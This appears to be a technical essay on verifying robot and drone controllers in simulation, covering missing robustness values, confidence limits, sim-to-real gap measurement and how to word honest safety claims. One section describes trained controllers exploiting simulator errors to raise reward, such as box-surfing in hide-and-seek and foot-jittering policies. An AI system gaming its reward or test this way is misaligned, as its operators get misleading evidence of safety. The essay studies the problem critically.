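She can report both conventions by dividing the permitted error between them. At 97.5 per cent confidence each, the limits for her batch of 1,000 rise from 4.05 to 4.26 per cent and from 1.08 to 1.19 per cent. Both limits are then correct with at least 95 per cent confidence, so she doesn't have to choose between the conventions afterwards.

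Deciding when to stop after seeing the results causes the same problem. Suppose she plans 299 landings, sees one failure, and continues to 473 because a test of that length allows one failure. Either test is valid by itself, but using both gives a controller with a 1 per cent failure rate two chances to pass, which raises the probability of wrongly approving it from 5 to 7.6 per cent.

Sequential methods allow for this. In the formula for $c_N$ above, the chance of error at sample size $N$ is at most $6\delta/(\pi^2N^2)$. These bounds sum to $\delta$ over all $N$, so the limit remains valid whenever the engineer stops. This is partly why the limit is so loose at 1,000 runs.

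Newer sequential methods for robots compare controllers. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) compares them using scores more detailed than success or failure. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) ranks several controllers and spends more trials on pairs that are hard to separate. The experimenter can stop at any time, and the probability of any wrong ranking stays below a chosen level. In the paper's tests, this took up to 50 per cent fewer hardware trials than earlier methods with comparable guarantees.

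AnyRank requires scores with a known minimum and maximum, so an engineer can fill in missing trials with whichever bound makes her claim harder to support. To show that controller B is better than controller A, she should give A's missing trials the maximum and B's the minimum.

### Worst-case and probabilistic margins

Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007) argue in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* that a probabilistic guarantee can be safer than a worst-case proof, although many control engineers have considered it riskier because it accepts a small share of failures. A worst-case proof covers only the range of conditions that somebody chose to include. For a broad class of linear systems, they prove that some condition outside that range always makes the system unstable.

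In one example, two uncertain physical parameters, $p$ and $q$, are independent and normally distributed. $p$ has a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 10, and $q$ has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5. The designer considers a box that extends 17 units either side of both means and contains 91 per cent of the probability. Controller A is stable everywhere in the box. Controller B is unstable in the corner where $p$ is high and $q$ is low, which covers 0.02 per cent of the box's area. A worst-case analysis therefore accepts A and rejects B.

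However, the box ends at $p = 7$, and A becomes unstable once $p$ reaches 10, which happens in 2.3 per cent of cases. B becomes unstable only when $p$ is at least twice $q$, which happens in about 0.02 per cent of cases, so A is 112 times as likely to fail as B. In another example, where the box contains 99 per cent of the probability, the worst-case controller is about 22,000 times as likely to fail.

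These ratios depend heavily on the assumed distribution. If a high $p$ always came with a correspondingly low $q$, with the same averages and standard deviations, B would fail in 0.62 per cent of cases and the ratio would drop from 112 to less than 4. The figure of 22,000 relies on a failure probability of about 3 in 10 million for B, calculated from the far tail of a bell curve. Confirming that probability by simulation would take around 10 million runs without a failure. The examples prove that a worst-case controller can be the riskier one, but not how often this happens in practice.

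Chen, Zhou and Aravena (2006), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, make a related objection to margins. They compare two controllers by the largest box of conditions in which each is always stable. The sizes are 49.6 and 46.4, so the first controller appears more robust. They then plot the share of the box in which each controller is stable as the box grows, and conclude from the curves that the second may be better. They recommend computing the whole curve because, they concede, designers generally do not know how likely conditions are to fall within a given box.

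Missing values are a reason for caution about both worst-case and probabilistic verification. If the engineer chooses her box to exclude starting states where the simulator diverges, her worst-case proof has the same gap as a failure rate that excludes them. The proof's boundary is explicit, though, so a client can check whether his drone will stay inside it. A probabilistic limit needs no such boundary if she counts the missing runs as failures, but it needs a distribution that matches the client's landings.

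*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. Its guarantee is probabilistic, but it holds for every distribution within a stated distance of the one that produced the calibration runs. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues developed it to handle differences between a simulator and the deployed system. One of the distances they describe, total variation, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

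Excluding the unmeasurable landings shifts the distribution by exactly $u$ on this scale. The event "the simulator cannot measure this landing" has probability $u$ before the engineer removes those landings and zero afterwards, and no other event's probability changes by more. She can therefore add $u$ to the failure rate for measurable landings to get a safe upper limit for all landings. With a failure rate of 0.51 per cent and a $u$ of 2.5 per cent, the limit is 3.01 per cent, almost exactly the 3 per cent she gets by counting the missing landings as failures.

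## What may be claimed from tests in simulation

Adding the unmeasurable share back to the failure rate makes the two conventions agree. Without this step, a developer can rank two controllers in the wrong order. Suppose she tests controllers A and B for the drone from the same 1,000 starting conditions and, for simplicity, uses no epsilon margin. A never breaks the requirement in a measurable run, but 40 of its runs have no robustness value. B breaks the requirement in 10 runs, and all its runs have a value. Her failure rates are 0% for A and 1% for B, but adding the unmeasurable share raises A's to 4%.

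| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed violations | 0 | 10 |
| Runs without a value | 40 | 0 |
| Failure rate with exclusion | 0 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Failure rate with failure counting | 4 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 95 per cent upper limit with exclusion | 0.31 per cent | 1.69 per cent |
| 95 per cent upper limit with failure counting | 5.18 per cent | 1.69 per cent |

Excluding the unmeasurable runs ranks controller A first, while counting them as failures ranks controller B first. Neither ranking justifies the claim that one controller is safer than the other. The tester may write that none of A's 960 measurable runs broke the requirement, or that at most 4 per cent of its 1,000 runs did. "No violations observed in 1,000 runs" is also true, but most readers would take it to mean that all 1,000 runs were safe.

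On these 1,000 starts, A ranks first if fewer than 10 of the 40 runs were violations, and B ranks first if more than 10 were. To settle the ranking, she can repeat the runs with a finer time step until 31 turn out safe or 11 turn out to be violations.

A claim about future runs needs a larger difference. A sign test calculates how often a fair coin would split the failures between two controllers at least this unevenly. If A and B never fail from the same start, a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level favours A only if at most 2 of A's 40 missing runs were violations, and B only if at least 23 were. With 3 to 22 violations, the difference could easily be due to chance.

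### How training turns failures into missing values

The developer should also look at how A came to have 40 missing values. Suppose an earlier version of A had 35 violations and 5 runs without a value. If runs without a value are excluded, further training reduced the failure rate from 3.5 per cent to zero. If they are counted as failures, the rate stayed at 4 per cent. The controller may have learned to avoid the mast, or to fly in a way that breaks the simulator before the drone gets there.

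Nobody has to intend this. Training adjusts a controller to raise its average reward, and discarding broken episodes changes the average. Let $u$ be the share of episodes that break, $R_m$ the average reward of the others and $R_b$ the reward assigned to a broken episode:

$$\text{all episodes: } (1-u)R_m + uR_b \qquad\qquad \text{broken episodes discarded: } R_m$$

Suppose a steady style of flying always earns 8 points, while an aggressive one earns 10 but breaks the simulator in 30 per cent of episodes. If a broken episode earns nothing, the aggressive style averages 7 points and training favours the steady one. If the software discards broken episodes, the aggressive style averages 10 and training favours that style instead, because the average includes no penalty for reaching states that the simulator cannot handle.

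The effect of discarding episodes follows from this arithmetic, while the documented cases concern the broader problem of controllers exploiting simulator errors. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a well-known case in which Baker and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The seekers eventually learned to get around the hiders' forts by surfing on boxes. The researchers had already changed the reward and the environment to stop an earlier exploit, but the agents kept finding new ones.

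An exploit that works in simulation can fail outright on a real robot. *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a walking robot for reinforcement-learning research, describes a policy that earned high rewards in simulation by switching its commands between extremes to jitter the robot's feet rapidly. The physical robot could not reproduce the movement.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) suggests a different way to train simulators from data. Developers usually train them to predict the next step accurately on average, but training steers a controller towards the places where the predictions are wrong. The proposed method therefore trains the simulator against an adversary that searches for the policy whose simulated reward differs most from its real reward.

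When verifying a controller, a developer can at least plot violations and missing values separately for each saved version. If one falls while the other rises by a similar amount, as with A, she should investigate before reporting an improvement.

### When every run has a value and the simulator is wrong

Even a complete set of robustness values can be misleading. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) rebuilt a neural simulator of a four-legged robot from 10,000 rows of recorded walking, none of which contained a fall. Controllers trained in some of the rebuilt versions fell in at most one of 512 simulated episodes, but they fell in all 80 episodes when tested with physics instead of the learned simulator.

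One fall in 512 episodes would give a 95 per cent upper limit of 0.9 per cent on the fall rate, and no convention for missing values would have corrected that limit. The simulators' training data contained no failures, so they hardly ever predicted one. The failed controllers' simulated states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of the original controller.

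The gap between simulator and reality is therefore a second unmeasured quantity. It affects every run, including those that look normal, and the developer cannot see it in the simulation records, whereas she knows which runs are affected by missing values.

### Measuring the gap on hardware

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, estimate the gap from a limited number of hardware measurements and then do the rest of the testing in simulation. Their method has four steps:

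1. Bring the robot to a random state and give it a random command.
2. After one time step of the model, compare the robot's actual state with the model's prediction. The distance between them is the gap for that step.
3. Repeat this $N$ times and call the largest gap Λ.
4. Add a random error of size up to Λ to every step of the model, and test the controller in this enlarged model.

The third step applies the sampling theorem to the largest of $N$ gaps instead of the lowest of $N$ robustness values.

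Akella and colleagues tried the method on the Robotarium, a laboratory of small wheeled robots, and on a four-legged robot. They modelled both as a simple vehicle that drives forwards or backwards and turns. For the Robotarium, 600 measurements gave a Λ of 0.198, which should cover at least 99.5 per cent of steps with 95 per cent confidence. A set of 2,400 measurements was consistent with this. They took 100 measurements for the four-legged robot, enough to cover 97 per cent of steps. The value 0.198 combines metres with radians because the state includes the robot's heading, so it does not mean a clearance of 19.8 cm.

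They then looked for controllers that could cross a field of obstacles safely in at least 99 per cent of cases, with 95 per cent confidence. Each verification step used 500 randomised scenarios (a figure caption gives 300, which would also be enough). They tested at least ten sets of controllers for each robot, which weakens the guarantee. If ten controllers each failed slightly more than 1 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 6 per cent with 500 scenarios and 39 per cent with 300. Tests of each final controller in a further 20,000 scenarios supported the result.

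On hardware, the controllers succeeded in all 40 randomised tests on the Robotarium and all 10 on the four-legged robot. These tests alone would support failure rates of at most 7 per cent and 26 per cent, respectively. A claim of a 1 per cent failure rate on hardware therefore depends on the enlarged model, and there are three reasons to be cautious about it.

First, Λ covers single steps, and a run in these tests could last 200 steps. If each step had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of exceeding Λ, only 37 per cent of 200-step runs would stay within it. Second, the enlarged model draws its errors evenly from all directions, so they partly cancel, whereas a real robot with a misaligned wheel drifts the same way at every step. Third, the measurements used random commands, but a trained controller may tend to issue the commands for which the model is worst.

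### From a gap to an epsilon margin

A bound on the gap can tell the engineer how large her epsilon margin should be. Suppose the simulator is wrong by at most Λ in each step, and let $e_t$ be the distance between the real and simulated drone after $t$ steps. Each step also changes the existing distance by some factor $a$. A controller that steers both drones back towards the same path has an $a$ below 1, while an unstable one has an $a$ above 1. Then

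$$e_{t+1} \le a\,e_t + \Lambda \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad e_T \le \Lambda\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{T-1})$$

For a 4-second landing with steps of 0.1 seconds, $T$ is 40. If Λ is 5 mm, the bound depends heavily on $a$:

| Factor $a$ | Largest distance after 40 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 m |
| 1 | 0.20 m |
| 1.05 | 0.60 m |

The drone's clearance from the mast can differ by no more than this distance, so with $a = 1$ the engineer's margin of 0.2 m is exactly enough. The completed landing with a simulated ρ of 0.3 m would have a real ρ of at least 0.1 m. With $a = 1.05$, the real drone could have come within about 0.2 m of the mast and broken the requirement.

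If the bound on the distance holds only with some probability, the engineer can add the two ways of being wrong:

$$P(\text{real violation}) \;\le\; P(\text{simulated run misses } \varepsilon \text{ or has no value}) + P(\text{distance exceeds } \varepsilon)$$

In her batch, 50 of 1,000 landings missed the margin or had no value, which gives a 95 per cent upper limit of 6.3 per cent. If a separate test showed with 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of landings drift more than 0.2 m from the simulation, she could claim a real failure rate of at most 7.3 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence. But that test would take 299 real landings, with none drifting more than 0.2 m, and that many real landings could verify the drone directly. Measuring single steps is therefore tempting, although they are difficult to combine.

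The landings without a robustness value stay in the first term whatever the margin, because there is no value to subtract the 0.2 m from. The same problem can occur when she measures the gap. If the simulator diverges on a comparison step, the gap for that step is infinite or undefined, and leaving it out gives a Λ that covers only the steps where the simulator did not diverge.

### Gaps that vary with the state

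A single Λ has to cover the worst state and command, so it may be larger than necessary elsewhere. Sangeerth and Jagtap train a neural network to give a separate bound on the gap for each state and command (*Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, 2025). They compare a simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator at many sampled points, then add a correction for the points in between, based on how fast the gap can change.

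One example is a robot with wheels that let it drive in any direction. With a controller designed using the simple model, the robot hit an obstacle in the detailed simulator. When the design included the gap between the model and the simulator, the robot reached its target safely. The method assumes that the simulator always gives the same result from the same state and command.

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, tested two controllers in a simulator with random noise. The first, based on an earlier gap function that ignored noise, collided with an obstacle 44 times in 1,000 runs from the same start. The second, based on their new gap function, had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

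The guarantee for the new controller is weaker than this result may make it seem. It holds with a probability of about 96 per cent and applies to the average trajectory. If half of all landings pass 0.4 m from the mast and half pass 1.4 m away, the average clearance is 0.9 m, but half of the landings break the 0.5 m requirement. The 1,000 runs without a collision are better evidence about individual runs, but only from that one start.

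The bounds can also be too loose to serve as a margin. The wheeled robot in this test can drive at most 0.01 m in a step of 0.01 seconds, but the bound on its position for that step is about 0.11 m in each direction. Over ten such steps with $a = 1$, the bounds add up to more than a metre. Sangeerth and colleagues avoid this by designing a controller that corrects errors as it goes.

The gap in both papers is between a simple model and a detailed simulator. A claim about a real robot must also account for the gap between the simulator and reality. Both papers assume this second gap is small and defer measuring it to later work.

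### Choosing the region

A developer can also make a claim easier to support by changing which starting states it covers. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo build this choice into training in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026). They begin with a small region of starting states from which a linear controller is provably safe under a simplified model. They train a neural controller on that region and test it from random starting states. If they find no violation, they can state with 99 per cent confidence that the controller fails from at most 1 per cent of starting states. They then stretch the region in one direction, retrain and test again. If they cannot find a controller that passes, they return to the last successful region and try another direction.

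The final region was 6.14 times as large as the original for a cart balancing a pole, and 224.04 times as large for a simulated quadrotor. The cart has 4 state variables and the quadrotor has 12, so if these figures are ratios of volumes, both regions grew by an average of about 57 per cent in each direction.

A claim about a larger region is not necessarily stronger. The quadrotor's original region takes up about 0.45 per cent of the final one, so a controller could fail from every start in the original region and still meet the 1 per cent limit for the final region. Curcio and colleagues tested the original region separately and found no violations.

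The choice of region changes the failure rates of other controllers too. A standard reinforcement-learning controller for the cart broke a safety limit from 13.7 per cent of starts in the original region and 20.2 per cent in the larger one. For the quadrotor, the rates were 8.6 and 18.7 per cent. Both rates in each pair are for the same type of controller, so a failure rate means little unless the region is stated with it.

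They also compared their neural controllers with the linear one on hardware. In six tests on the real cart, some with a large fan blowing at it, a neural controller trained with sensor and motor noise steadied the cart in 58 to 86 time steps. The linear controller took more than 900 steps in five of the six. With the fan on, both neural controllers flew the real quadrotor around its course, but the linear controller failed to. The linear controller's proof had not covered the fan or the differences between its model and the real quadrotor.

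Controllers from the first stage of training had also passed verification, but only for the small region. When transferred, one of the two cart controllers failed to steady the pole, and neither quadrotor controller completed its course in a more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is essential for transfer. The final controllers had also trained for longer, so these tests do not separate the effect of the larger region from that of the longer training.

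If all 40 of controller A's unmeasurable runs began less than 1.5 m from the mast, the drone engineer could deal with the missing values by limiting the claim to starts at least 1.5 m away. Unlike exclusion, this rule depends only on something the client can check before each flight, so he knows when the claim applies. But she has to draw new runs from the smaller region. The usual confidence level doesn't hold if she reuses the old runs, because she used their results to choose the boundary.

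### When simulators disagree

Running the same test in several simulators may reveal errors that go unnoticed in one. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) tested three lane-keeping neural networks this way. They call a failure valid if it also occurs in the other simulators. On average, 47 per cent of the failures found with a single simulator were valid. When they searched with two simulators at once and checked the results in a third, 70 per cent were valid.

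Part of this difference may come from the check itself. A failure had to recur in all five repeats in every simulator that had not been used in the search. Failures found with two simulators therefore had to recur in five repeats, and those found with one had to recur in ten. If a road makes the car fail 90 per cent of the time in every simulator, the car has a 59 per cent chance of failing all five repeats and a 35 per cent chance of failing all ten.

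A developer who wants to find faults in the network can reasonably start with failures on which the simulators agree. Discarding the other failures would be risky in a safety claim. Sorokin and colleagues compared simulators with each other, not with a real car, and the one simulator that shows a failure may be correct. Suppose each simulator reproduces a real fault 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Requiring two more simulators to confirm each failure would discard 36 per cent of the real faults that the first one found.

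Discarding disagreements also tends to remove the narrow passes and narrow failures that an epsilon margin is supposed to catch. To save time, Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict disagreements, and their search skipped roads where the predicted probability of disagreement was above 70 per cent. When they plotted the predictions, these roads lay between those where the car clearly passed and those where it clearly failed.

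A margin can resolve some of these disagreements. In the study, the car fails if it strays more than 2.2 m from the centre of its lane. If it strays 2.1 m in one simulator and 2.3 m in another, the robustness values are 0.1 and −0.1 m, so the verdicts differ. If a pass requires a margin of 0.2 m, the run fails in both. If the verdicts still differ, the developer can record the run as unresolved and count it as a failure in an upper bound until she finds the cause.

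### Wording the claim

Vehicle regulators already require some of this information. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, lets manufacturers use simulation as evidence if they show that their tools are credible. As part of this, they must explore the input settings widely enough to find combinations that make the tools unstable or unrealistic. For the drone, this would document the conditions in which the simulator diverged. The engineer would still have to decide how to score the diverged landings, and should state that decision in the claim.

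For her 1,000 landings with the margin, assuming that all 25 missing values came from divergence, she could write:

In MuJoCo, with a time step of 0.002 seconds, the controller attempted 1,000 landings. Their starting positions (2 to 3 m from the mast) and wind speeds (up to 10 m/s) were independent, uniform random draws. A landing counted as safe if the drone stayed at least 0.7 m from the mast throughout, which is the required 0.5 m plus a margin of 0.2 m for simulator error. Of the 1,000 landings, 950 were safe, 25 came closer than 0.7 m (5 of them closer than 0.5 m), and 25 had no robustness value because the simulator diverged. The failure rate in this sample is therefore between 2.5 and 5 per cent. A rule fixed before the test counts landings without a value as failures, which gives 95 per cent confidence that at most 6.3 per cent of simulated landings from this distribution would fail.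 The 0.2 m margin is an assumption, because nobody has yet compared these simulations with a real drone.

The client tolerates a failure rate of 3 per cent, so he cannot approve the controller on this evidence. If she had excluded the 25 diverged landings and reported only the resulting rate of 2.6 per cent, he might have approved it.
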